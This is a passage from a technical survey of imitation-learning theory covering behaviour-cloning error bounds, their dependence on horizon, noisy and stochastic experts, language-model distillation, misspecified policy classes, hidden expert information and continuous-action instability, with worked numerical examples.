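Dependence on the horizon H can also return through ln|Π|. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies that follow the same rule at every step, so ln|Π| is about 139. The bound 2R · ln(|Π|/δ)/n then falls below R after 284 demonstrations at 95% confidence. If the policy may follow a separate rule at each of 100 steps, ln|Π| is a hundred times larger and about 27,700 demonstrations are needed. When each step has its own rule and its own reward, both R and ln|Π| grow with H, so the bound grows with H².

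In practice, nearly all learners reuse the same parameters at every step, as a language model does for every word. Foster and colleagues also cover some infinite classes. For policies built from d fixed features, they replace ln|Π| with d times a logarithm that contains H. Large networks are a problem here, as they were for classes of rewards. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the bound guarantees nothing with 44 million trajectories or fewer.

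Foster and colleagues argue that the logarithmic loss tolerates imperfect training better than counting wrong actions does. In their comparison, an excess of ε in the logarithmic loss adds about R·ε to the gap, while an excess of ε in the error rate can add RH·ε. But they measure the first excess per trajectory and the second per step. If a learner makes κ extra mistakes per trajectory, the gap grows by only about R·κ, so much of this advantage comes from the difference in units. The clearer advantage of the logarithmic loss is that it works for stochastic experts.

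### The discounted version

Foster and colleagues consider only episodes of fixed length. The derivation below extends their argument to discounted returns by again treating discounting as a probability 1−γ that the episode stops after each step.

Run the expert and the learner side by side, and let ρ_γ be the probability that they disagree before the episode stops. Until then they collect the same rewards. However long the episode has lasted when they first disagree, it will last another 1/(1−γ) steps on average, counting the current one. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the disagreement therefore costs at most R_max/(1−γ) on average. The stopping rule doesn't depend on the policy, so cloning is still maximum-likelihood estimation, and ρ_γ ≤ D² still holds for a deterministic expert. This gives

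J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ (R_max/(1−γ)) · 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

with one factor of the effective horizon instead of two. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and the other numbers as before, the gap is at most 3.4 out of a possible 100. If an episode's total reward can never exceed R, for instance because only one success pays, then R replaces R_max/(1−γ) and the discount factor drops out.

The recordings must also stop at random, which a designer can arrange by cutting long recordings at random steps. On average, n recordings contain n/(1−γ) state-action pairs. In terms of the number of pairs m, the bound is 2R_max · ln(|Π|/δ)/((1−γ)²m), which is within a factor of two of the per-state bound for m independent pairs and a deterministic expert. The bound still contains the second factor of the effective horizon, but longer recordings offset it by supplying more pairs.

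### Experts who choose at random

The probability ρ is no use for a stochastic expert, because even a perfect copy would disagree with it. An expert that tosses a coin at every step almost certainly disagrees with its own copy somewhere in a long episode. Foster and colleagues use a variance instead:

σ² = Σₜ E[ (Q^{π_E}(sₜ, aₜ) − V^{π_E}(sₜ))² ]

The average is over the expert's own runs, so σ² measures how much the expert's random choices matter to its return. Leaving out constants, the gap is then at most

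√(σ² · ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · ln n · ln(|Π|/δ)/n

For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and the bound matches the earlier one up to the factor ln n. The value of σ² is also zero if the expert randomizes only between equally good actions. Otherwise, the square-root term dominates for large n, and halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations.

The proof expresses the gap as a sum of the expert's advantages along the learner's runs, using the learner-states form of the performance difference lemma. Along the expert's own runs, this sum has mean zero and variance σ². A general inequality bounds how much the mean can change between two distributions in terms of their Hellinger distance and the mean square of the sum under each. The sum could be very large on the learner's runs, but it rarely exceeds a moderate multiple of R on the expert's runs, so the proof truncates the sum at about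 that size.

Although σ² is a sum of H terms, it never exceeds the variance of the expert's total reward, which is at most R². With R = 1, the bound therefore still does not depend explicitly on H. With rewards at every step, σ can be of order H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap then grows as H². The growth is only linear in H if no single action can raise or lower the expert's expected return by more than a constant. This condition is stricter than recoverability, which limits only the losses.

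### Tests with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying episode length while scaling rewards so that the expert's average return was at most 1. They used lengths from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The experts were neural networks, and each learner had the same architecture with newly initialized weights. For a given number of trajectories, the gap in return hardly changed with length in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. Longer trajectories contain more state-action pairs, and these two tasks don't get harder as episodes get longer.

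The theorem explains the BeamRider result better than the Walker2d one. Walker2d's actions are continuous, so a learner almost never repeats the expert's action exactly. This makes ρ equal to 1, so the bound is no better than R.

In the language test, a small transformer had to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here the gap did grow with the number of symbols it had to add. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, and a complexity measure based on the size of the expert network's weights did rise with length. In a simple driving task, both the gap and this measure rose only slightly. These results fit the theory but test it weakly, because a larger ln|Π| could explain almost any increase in the gap after the fact.

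### Limits that no learner can beat

Foster and colleagues' lower bound of order H/n for deterministic experts comes from a simple problem. Each episode starts in either a common state or a rare one and stays there for all H steps. The rare state has probability of order 1/n, and the two candidate experts differ only there. If that probability is exactly 1/n, there is about a 37% chance that none of n recordings starts in the rare state. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess lowers its return by H in one episode in n, on average. Questioning the expert does not help if the rare state never comes up.

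For stochastic experts, they construct problems with three states, two actions and two candidate experts in which every learner has at least a one-in-eight chance of falling short of the expert's return by a constant times √(σ²/n). *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that even if the learner can also practise in the environment, the number of demonstrations it needs to come within ε of the expert's return must grow as σ²/ε².

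Rajaraman and colleagues get higher limits because they assume less about the expert. They consider a finite set of |S| states and let the expert use a separate rule at each step. The table compares the rates for rewards of up to 1 per step, omitting constants and logarithms.

| What the learner knows about the expert | Transitions | Gap after n demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, in Π, steps share parameters | unknown | H · ln\|Π\| / n |
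| Stochastic, in Π, steps share parameters | unknown | H · √(ln\|Π\| / n) |
| Deterministic, separate rule for each step | unknown | \|S\| · H² / n |
| Deterministic, separate rule for each step | known | \|S\| · H^{3/2} / n |

Rajaraman and colleagues obtain the |S|H²/n rate for plain cloning by counting unseen states. If the expert is in a state with probability p at some step, that state is missing from all n recordings of the step with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The state's expected contribution to the error is p(1−p)ⁿ, which is at most about 1/n. Summing over states bounds the expected error at each step by about |S|/n, and the older conversion multiplies this by H².

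They also prove that no learner can do better in general. In their worst case, each correct action leads to a fresh random state, and any other action leads to a state with no further reward. At every step, the learner has a chance of about |S|/n of meeting a state it has not seen at that step. If the expert followed the same rule at every step, seeing a state once at any step would be enough, and this would remove one factor of H.

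Querying the expert doesn't improve this rate. A learner that departs from the expert's action enters the dead-end state, where the expert's answers give it no useful information. Its best plan is to follow the expert throughout, which gives it the same information as a recorded demonstration. This argument depends on mistakes being permanent. When the learner can correct mistakes with little loss of return and the steps share no parameters, a version of DAgger replaces one factor of H with the recoverability μ.

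For stochastic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a rate of |S|H² ln(n)/n, averaged over possible data sets. This is compatible with the square-root lower bound, which concerns how often a learner does badly. Suppose only one of two actions is rewarded, an expert picks it half the time, and a learner copies the frequency it sees in 1,000 recordings. The learner's average gap to the expert is zero, because it overshoots as often as it undershoots. But in about one data set in six, it falls short by more than 0.016. A designer who will train only one learner therefore needs the bound that holds with high probability.

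### Counting answers instead of episodes

All these rates count episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the states that the expert labels. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one random state from the run and asks the expert about that state only. For a deterministic expert in a finite class Π, they prove that after N answers the gap is at most

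μH · (ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N

If an answer costs C times as much as a recorded state-action pair, the budget for N answers would pay for CN/H full demonstrations, and the bound for cloning is on the order of RH · ln|Π|/(CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, which is 1,000 for a task with 1,000 steps, a reward of up to 1 at each step, and μ = 1.

This is compatible with the lower bound of H/n, because STAGGER needs a new episode for every label. It therefore saves the expert's time but not the learner's. On four simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks.

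### When the learner knows the transitions

Knowing how the environment responds to each action lets a learner plan its way back from mistakes. In their 2020 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, that does this with half of the recordings set aside:

1. It copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half of the recordings.
2. It considers the runs that pass through at least one state missing from that half, and estimates from the second half how often the expert then reaches each later state and action.
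3. It chooses its remaining actions so that, according to the known transitions, its own frequencies on such runs match these estimates as closely as possible.

For a deterministic expert, the gap is of order |S|H^{3/2}/n. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain the exponent in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. The chance of having met an unseen state by step t is at most about |S|t/n. Only this small part of the distribution needs estimating, and estimating it from n samples gives an error of about |S|√t/n. Summing this error over the H steps gives the factor H^{3/2}. With 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, the rate is 1 for MIMIC-MD and 10 for cloning. A learner that matches the raw frequencies of all states would have a rate of H√(|S|/n), or 3.2.

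Their 2021 paper also proves that the exponent 3/2 is the best possible with three or more states. The proof uses a link between imitating an expert and estimating its return. Suppose a learner's gap is at most ε under every reward function between 0 and 1. If r is such a function, so is 1−r, and the bounds under both put the learner's return under r within ε of the expert's. Anyone who later specifies r can therefore compute the learner's return and use it as an estimate of the expert's, so imitation is at least as hard as this kind of estimation.

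In their hardest example, the expert has about a 1/n chance at each step of reaching a fork, where it chooses between a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step and one that gives none. Its choice can differ from step to step, and the recordings don't show what it would choose at a constant fraction of the steps. If the unseen choices are like coin tosses, they partly cancel, so the uncertainty about where the expert ends up grows with √H instead of H. Reward then accumulates over H steps, so the uncertainty about the expert's return is on the order of H^{3/2}/n.

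An optimal expert would always choose the rewarding state at this fork, so a single recorded choice would show the learner which state to choose. For this family of problems, Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the gap to order H/n, up to logarithmic factors, for any reward that makes the expert optimal. With three states and a reward only at the last step, the gap falls to 1/n. If the transitions are unknown, knowing that the expert is optimal does not improve the worst-case rate of |S|H²/n.

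## Experts who err, exceed the learner's policy class or see more

The trajectory bounds compare the learner with the policy that produced the recordings. They also assume that this policy belongs to the learner's class and acts only on what the learner can see. Real recordings often break these conditions. A typist makes slips that nobody wants a program to copy, a small network may be unable to reproduce a large one, and a human driver notices a hand signal that the car's camera misses. The learner can then fit its recordings as well as possible and still fall well short of the expert it was meant to match.

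### Experts who make random errors

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose actions are partly noise. In every state it follows

π_η = (1−η)·π_E + η·ν

so it takes an action from the clean policy π_E with probability 1−η and one from a noise distribution ν otherwise. The learner sees only π_η, but its value gap is measured against π_E.

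Suppose a terminal pays 1 if the user types a password of H keys, and locks at the first wrong key. The clean expert always succeeds. If H = 100 and the noisy expert hits a wrong key with probability η = 0.05 at each step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. A learner that clones the noisy expert perfectly has the same success rate. Its gap to the noisy expert is zero, as the clean-expert bound guarantees, but its gap to the clean expert is 0.994.

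A learner that knows η and ν can correct for the noise. It computes the noisy version of every candidate policy, picks the candidate whose noisy version best fits the recordings, and runs that candidate without the noise. But few recordings may contain the information it needs. If two candidates differ only in the last key, only recordings that reach that key can distinguish them. These are a fraction (1−η)^{H−1} of the total, or one in 160, and at H = 500 the fraction is one in 1.3 × 10¹¹. The clean expert reaches the last key every time, so a learner that guesses that key wrong loses the entire return.

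Sriraman and colleagues prove that the corrected form of cloning needs at most about (1−η)^{−(H+2)} times as many demonstrations as cloning a clean expert. The bound holds if the noise is not much more likely than the candidate policies to choose the actions those policies use, which is always true of deterministic policies. The H in the exponent reflects the steps at which a recording must stay uncorrupted, and the 2 reflects the difficulty of separating the clean action from noise at a single step. They also construct problems with three actions in which the number of demonstrations any offline learner needs grows exponentially with H. The table gives the factor for several noise levels.

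| Noise η | H = 100 | H = 500 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 155 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.05 | 190 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁴⁴ |

The factor is roughly e^{ηH}, so noise does little harm when ηH is well below 1. This factor is a worst case. If the terminal accepted wrong keys and moved on to the next key, every recording would show the last key, and the factor would not grow with H.

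### Asking a noisy expert again

Querying the expert on the states the learner visits keeps the noise out of the trajectory. Once the learner has worked out the first 99 keys, it reaches the last one in every episode. The noisy expert names the right key there 95% of the time, so a handful of answers is enough to identify it.

Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL. It keeps a weight on every candidate policy and, in each round, runs the weighted mixture for one episode. The noisy expert gives an action for every state in that episode. NAIL then raises the weights of the candidates whose noisy versions make those answers probable. At the end it returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. If NAIL knows η and ν and the class contains π_E, then after n rounds the expected squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the clean expert's trajectories is at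 most a constant times

(H/(1−η)) · √(ln|Π|/n)

With a stochastic expert, as with a clean one, a small gap in return requires a much smaller squared distance and therefore many more rounds.

Knowing the noise exactly is unrealistic. A second algorithm doesn't need this knowledge if the clean expert is deterministic, η is at most some α, the noise gives no single action a probability above ρ, and α(1+ρ) < 1. The last condition ensures that the expert's clean action is its most frequent answer in every state, since that action has probability at least 1−α and any other has at most αρ. The expected squared distance is then of order ln|Π|/((1−α(1+ρ))²n), with no factor of H. Without some such condition, the learner cannot identify the clean expert from the answers. If an expert answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, the clean expert might always choose A, with noise producing the B answers, or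 might itself choose at random.

All three bounds apply for a million candidates, a deterministic expert, η = α = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and a target of 0.1 for the squared distance. Ignoring constants, the offline bound is 26,000 recordings at H = 100 and 2 × 10¹³ at H = 500. NAIL's bound is 15 million rounds at H = 100 and 380 million at H = 500, so it is worse than the offline bound at the shorter length despite being polynomial. The algorithm for unknown noise needs about 155 rounds at either length. Each online round also requires H answers from the expert.

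### Distilling language models

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In offline distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word).

The theory of noisy experts suggests using as the loss a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy expert's answers and those of a noisy version of the learner, on states the learner reaches when it runs as it will in use. Sriraman and colleagues bound the squared distance to the clean expert by a constant times (1−η)⁻² times this divergence. A student that will always write its most probable next token in use should therefore do so during training too, while the loss compares its full probabilities with the teacher's. Standard on-policy distillation samples the student's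 text at random, which adds the student's own errors to the teacher's. The experiments use this loss with ordinary gradient descent and add no noise to the student, so they do not test NAIL's weighting scheme.

In one experiment, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 0.29% of its solutions had no errors. Offline training failed, and so did standard on-policy distillation, even after three million examples. Both versions of the proposed loss, one for each direction of the divergence, reached perfect accuracy. This test is especially hard for students that sample their text, because the teacher also answers at random once the student has made a mistake. One standard method stayed near chance even when η was 0.

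The other experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a one-billion-parameter teacher and a student about a quarter of that size. The noise came from raising the teacher's temperature, which evens out its token probabilities before sampling. The teacher scored 59.89% at temperature 1 and 0% at temperature 4, and the untrained student scored 9.09%. With the temperature-4 teacher, offline training and standard on-policy distillation left the student at 0%, while the proposed loss raised it modestly above its starting score. A higher temperature does not change which token is most probable, so the teacher's probabilities still showed which tokens it preferred, even though its sampled answers were wrong. With the temperature-1 teacher, all the online methods clearly beat offline training, and the best scored about 40%.

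These results are compatible with those of Zhang, Gai and colleagues, who found no benefit from interaction when the aim was to match the expert's existing accuracy. Interaction helps when the student is meant to beat the teacher's sampled text and a single slip tends to ruin what follows. A developer could estimate ηH for the teacher's solutions before choosing a method. If 5% of the tokens in 500-token solutions are unrecoverable slips, discarding the flawed solutions does not help, because almost no solutions remain. If the teacher usually notices and corrects its slips, the exponential factor does not apply, and offline training may be good enough.

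### When no available policy equals the expert

If the expert's policy is outside Π, the best a learner can hope for is to do about as well as the closest policy in Π. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the goal as

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C · min over π in Π of D²(π, expert) + sampling error

where D² is again the squared Hellinger distance between trajectories. More data removes the sampling error but not the first term. The approximation factor C measures how much worse the algorithm's choice can be than the best available one, and the gap in return grows with its square root.

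For plain cloning, C can be infinite. Suppose one candidate matches the expert except that it never uses a word that occurs in 1% of the expert's documents. Its squared distance from the expert is only about 0.01, but it gives probability zero to any document with that word. Once such a document appears in the data, cloning prefers any candidate that gives every document a positive probability, even a poor one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that C is of order H·ln W if every candidate gives each action at least 1/W of the expert's probability for it. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1−δ, plain cloning has a further factor of 1/δ. They remove this factor by training on separate batches of data and choosing among the results.

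The factor H arises because the logarithmic loss adds up errors over steps. For example, suppose a deterministic expert is recorded in episodes of 1,000 steps and the learner has two candidate policies. Candidate A matches the expert except in one episode in 10,000, where it assigns probability ½ to the expert's action at every step. Candidate B assigns probability 0.99994 to the expert's action at every step of every episode. A departs from the expert in 0.01% of episodes and B in 5.8%. But A's average loss per episode is 0.0001 × 1,000 × ln 2 = 0.069 and B's is 0.060, so with unlimited recordings cloning chooses B.

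The ρ-estimator, from the statistics literature, avoids this and makes C a constant. It compares candidates in pairs on whole episodes, using a function of their likelihood ratio bounded between −1 and 1. The rare bad episodes can then count against A by at most 0.0001 on average, and the estimator selects A. But the learner has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network.

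Rohatgi and colleagues show that no method that adds up separate losses for each step can guarantee a factor below order H, even if it knows the expert's policy exactly. The extra error in their construction is negligible, because the best candidate's squared distance is only 2^{−H}. In their more worrying example, for the logarithmic loss, the best candidate has squared distance ε², but cloning chooses one with squared distance of order ε²H. With ε² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the possible gap in return rises from 1% of R to about 32%.

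More computation can reduce the factor, within limits. For models that apply a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm achieves a constant factor, or even certain factors that grow more slowly than any power of H. With only two possible tokens, however, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of ⌈H/K⌉ for any constant K. At H = 1,000, K = 10 reduces the factor from about 1,000 to 100 but lengthens the running time. Distillation has one advantage, because the teacher's probabilities are available. Mixing a small share of them into each candidate's probabilities during training replaces ln W with ln(Hn), where n is the number of recordings, so a single forbidden word no longer determines the outcome.

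### Practising where the learner can actually go

A learner that can try out its policy has another option, which is to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are costly. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, first show what is possible with unlimited computation. If the learner knows the environment's transitions, an algorithm called STILE compares every pair of policies and guarantees, for rewards between 0 and 1,

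J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ (3/(1−γ)) · min over π′ in Π of ‖d_π′ − d_E‖₁ + sampling error

The norm is twice the total variation distance between occupancy measures. The occupancy bound for the closest policy in Π would be half the norm divided by 1−γ, so STILE's guarantee is six times weaker at any effective horizon. But comparing every pair of policies is infeasible for neural networks. A lower bound that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take from earlier work shows that some extra structure is necessary. In some tree-shaped problems, finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of queries proportional to |Π|, which can be as large as 2^H, even if the expert reveals its value for every action the learner asks about.

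Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, is a form of reward matching. To avoid searching the whole tree, it starts practice episodes in states taken from recordings. With unlimited expert data, the gap after n rounds is at most

H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H·√(ln|ℛ|/n)

where ε_opt is the error in improving the policy and ℛ is the class of rewards. The term ε_Π measures what the restriction to Π costs. It is the largest difference, over the learner's policies and the rewards in ℛ, between the improvement that free choice of actions would allow on the expert's states and the improvement that some policy in Π can achieve.

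Espinosa-Dice and colleagues stress that the misspecification term is linear in H when ε_Π stays bounded by a constant. This is a weak guarantee, because rewards are at most 1 per step and no gap can exceed H anyway. The bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1, and ε_Π can grow with H. Suppose every policy in Π swerves into the ditch with probability at least 0.001 per step. At H = 100, a swerve loses about 50 steps of reward on average, so ε_Π is about 0.05 and the term is about 5. At H = 200, ε_Π is about 0.1 and the term is about 20, so the term still grows quadratically in H. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not capture cliff-like problems, where no policy can recover from a mistake.

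The choice of starting states matters more in practice. Practising from the expert's states is wasted effort if the learner can't reach them or can't continue from them as the expert would. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend adding states from policies the learner could follow itself, even if the expert does better. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a barrier blocking the expert's route. GUITAR, starting from states on a route open to the learner, was the only interactive method that solved the maze. Adding states the learner could reach also sped up learning when its limbs had different lengths from the expert's, while cloning did poorly. In these main experiments, however, the extra states came from the best policy available to the learner, which a designer would normally still be trying to find.

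### When only the expert sees which door pays

When the expert sees something the learner can't, the learner can match the expert's recorded behavior exactly and still earn a lower return. Suppose that in each episode a coin toss decides which of two identical doors hides a reward of 1. The expert can see which door it is and always opens it, so its return is 1. In the recordings, the expert opens each door half the time, and nothing the learner can observe predicts which one. The learner therefore also opens each door half the time. Its action frequencies equal the expert's given everything it can observe, so the distance between their recorded occupancy measures is zero, but its return averages 0.5.

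The occupancy bound fails here because the reward does not depend only on the recorded state and action. If the state includes the position of the reward, the bound holds again. The expert then spends half its time on each of two pairs, "left pays, open left" and "right pays, open right", while the learner spends a quarter on each of the four pairs. The total variation distance is 0.5, equal to the gap. The learner cannot measure this distance, even with more recordings. It also cannot match the expert, because it gets one choice and no clues, so any way of choosing a door earns 0.5.

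Partial clues reduce the gap. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that computes the probability of each hidden state from its history, draws one state from those probabilities, and does what the expert would do there. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, the gap is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the average probability that the learner gives to states other than the most likely one. For the two doors, the bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, twice the true gap. The bound soon becomes useless in longer tasks, since a doubt of 1% at each of 100 steps makes it 2.

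Song and colleagues compared this kind of imitation with reinforcement learning from images on simulated walking tasks. Imitation became less competitive as they added random motion to the robots, which keeps introducing new uncertainty about the state. Training the expert with extra random motion could make it easier to imitate.

### Working out the hidden information from experience

Now suppose the same door pays throughout an episode, and a light shows after each choice whether it was right. The learner can find the paying door by trying both. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, show why a learner trained only on recordings may fail to find it even with the full history. The expert knew which door paid, so its recorded actions are evidence about the hidden door. An offline learner treats its own past actions as if the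 expert had chosen them, even though they are not evidence of which door pays.

A better expert can be harder to imitate from recordings. Suppose the expert opens the paying door 95% of the time and the light is right 80% of the time. The learner opens the left door at random, and the light signals "wrong". The correct probability that the left door pays is 0.2. The offline learner also multiplies in the expert's probability of opening left, which gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 if left pays and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 if right pays, so it considers left 83% likely. It will probably open left again, and a second "wrong" raises its confidence to 96%. With an expert who is right only 60% of the time, the first "wrong" would have lowered the learner's probability for left to 27%.

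In a version with five choices, Swamy and colleagues found that a small change in either error rate could switch the offline learner from matching the expert to repeating its first choice forever. A learner that did not treat its own actions as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. In a simulated running task where only the expert saw the target speed, adding the last five steps of history made a cloned policy worse but caused no comparable loss for DAgger.

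Their theorem covers learners that interact with the environment. If the history eventually reveals what matters about the hidden context, and the learner's matching error on the states it visits tends to zero, its average reward per step approaches the expert's. For methods such as DAgger, the recoverability μ multiplies any remaining error. Early losses don't affect the long-run average, but they do lower a discounted return. The guarantee also doesn't help if opening the wrong door ends the episode.

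Learners that cannot interact need stronger assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what only the expert sees from noise that nobody sees. In their example of airline pricing, the expert knows about seasonal demand but not about the fluctuating operating costs that also disturb prices. These disturbances can last several steps and affect both the recorded states and the recorded actions, so cloning learns the resulting correlation as if it were part of the expert's policy. Shao and colleagues instead predict each action from the history up to k steps earlier, before the current disturbance began. This works if the noise is additive in the action and becomes independent after k steps, and if the learner knows an upper bound on k.

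For episodes of T steps and a deterministic expert, they bound the gap by T²(cεν + 2δ). Here ε is the error in fitting the policy, ν grows as older history becomes a weaker guide to the present, and c measures how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in the action. δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history does not reveal, and more data does not reduce it. With T = 500 and rewards of up to 1 per step, a δ of 0.001 makes the bound trivial. In tests with 40 recordings of 500 steps each, the method still came closest to the expert in the pricing task and in three simulated robot tasks, although its advantage shrank as k rose towards 20.

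### Actions the expert never needs

In the earlier example of a single choice between two doors, suppose the learner can look through a keyhole to see where the reward is, but looking reduces its return by c. A learner that looks first earns 1−c, which is more than the 0.5 expected from guessing if c is below 0.5. The expert already knows where the reward is and never looks, so its recordings are the same whatever the value of c. Asking the expert more questions doesn't help either, because it will always say which door to open and never suggest looking first.

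*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a harsher version, in which one door hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening at the doors carries a penalty of 1. Without discounting, a learner that copies the expert's frequencies averages −45, while one that listens first, with perfect hearing, earns 9 and the expert earns 10. Listening therefore recovers all of the gap except the 1-point penalty.

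Their method infers a probability distribution over rewards from the demonstrations, taking into account that each expert knew its own hidden context. The designer specifies which unseen actions are safe ways to explore and roughly how large a penalty they carry. The learner then trains in a simulator to find the policy with the highest average return, given its remaining uncertainty about the context. Vuorio and colleagues state that the problem could not be solved without prior information about the penalty for exploring.

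The result depends heavily on the value assigned to listening. In tests with unreliable hearing, when listening was valued nearly as highly as finding the treasure, the learner listened many times before choosing a door and usually chose correctly. When the two were valued equally, it never opened a door. Lower values led to less listening and more encounters with the tiger. In a larger maze, a middle range of values produced about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward. These tests gave the learner the correct rule for updating its beliefs and the list of listening states. The method also gives no bound on the gap between the learner and the expert, because the learner's policy is optimal only for the costs the designer has assumed.

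## Continuous actions, changed environments and reacting agents

Total variation distance doesn't measure how close two different actions are. If an expert driver holds the wheel at 3.00 degrees and a learner holds it at 3.01, the distance between their actions is 1, the same as if the learner had turned hard into a wall.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers an expert whose action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From n noiseless examples, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its action still differs from the expert's with probability 1. In that case, the bounds for discrete actions never improve on the trivial limit, however many examples the learner has.

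A useful bound has to measure how far apart the actions are. Suppose that changing one action by a distance x changes the learner's later return by at most L·x. In the expert-states form of the performance difference lemma, each advantage is then at most L times the distance between the expert's action and the learner's, so

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ L · ε / (1−γ)

where ε is now the average distance between the two actions over the expert's states. This looks like a bound with a single factor of the effective horizon, but L depends on what the learner does after the change. If its later actions damp the disturbance, L stays small. If they amplify it, L can grow exponentially with the number of steps that remain.

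### Two systems with the same recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues show that such amplification can occur even in environments that look easy. Their environments and experts are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any small disturbance fades exponentially, whether the expert is in control or a fixed sequence of actions runs regardless of the state. The learner has recordings but does not know how the environment responds to actions.

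The proof rests on a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. With one choice of the free parameter, the state is a pair of numbers (x, y), the action is a pair (u, v), and the next state is:

- System A: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v
- System B: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u and y′ = 0.2y + v

The expert in system A chooses u = −1.4x − 0.6y and v = 0.6x. The expert in system B chooses u = 0.9x − 0.6y and v = 0. In both systems, x becomes 0 at the next step and y shrinks to a fifth of its size. If the recordings start with x = 0, they look the same in both systems, with u = −0.6y, v = 0 and x staying at 0.

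A smooth learner that matches these recordings must choose roughly u = ax − 0.6y near the origin, for some number a that the recordings do not determine. Each step then multiplies a small deviation in x by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. These multipliers differ by 2.3, so whatever a is, at least one of them has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. In that system, a deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 within 50 steps.

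Taking no action would be safe because both systems return to zero by themselves. But system A does so partly through the term 0.6y, which the recorded action cancels. The expert makes up for this by responding to x, but that response never appears in the recordings.

In the full proof, some episodes start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curve that the learner can estimate only to within some error ε_n from n recordings. This error moves x away from zero one step later. For any offline learner with a smooth policy, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the expected extra cost in some problem of the family is at least a constant times

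min(1.05^H · ε_n, c)

where c depends on how smooth the policy is. The result also covers policies that add random noise, if the noise does not depend on the state. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε_n shrinks like 1/n, every 14 extra steps double the number of recordings needed. Knowing the cost function does not help, because the theorem restricts the form of the policy and not the training method. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by ruling out policies that amplify deviations.

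The theorem has no discounting, but its mechanism depends strongly on the discount factor. A deviation that starts at ε and grows by a factor g per step has a total discounted size of ε/(1−gγ) if gγ is below 1. In the two-system example, this requires γ below 0.87. Above that, the deviation grows until the cost reaches its ceiling. Suppose each step costs 1 once the deviation reaches 1. With γ = 0.99, an initial deviation of 0.001 then costs about 60 out of a possible 100. Making the initial deviation a thousand times smaller delays the failure from step 50 to step 99, but the cost is still 37.

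### Policies and data that avoid the exponential

The lower bound applies to smooth policies that depend only on the current state. In a one-dimensional example by Simchowitz and colleagues, the action u turns a deviation x into either 2x + u or −2x + u at the next step, and the learner does not know which. (The 2 can be any known multiplier above 1.) Near zero, a smooth policy is approximately u = kx, and for any k the deviation at least doubles in one of the two cases.

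A policy that alternates between u = −2x and u = 2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two choices is always right, though it may first multiply the deviation by four. A policy that does not depend on time can toss a coin between the two actions, or switch between them abruptly as the size of x passes certain thresholds. The coin-tossing policy has a small chance of a long run of wrong choices, but if deviations are capped at 1, its expected deviation never exceeds the square root of the initial deviation.

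None of this is enough in general if the environment is unstable without control. For such environments, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 2^H · ε_n, up to a constant cap, for every offline learner. The bound holds even for policies with memory, randomness or abrupt switches. The construction needs more state variables as H grows, but 43 are enough for 100 steps.

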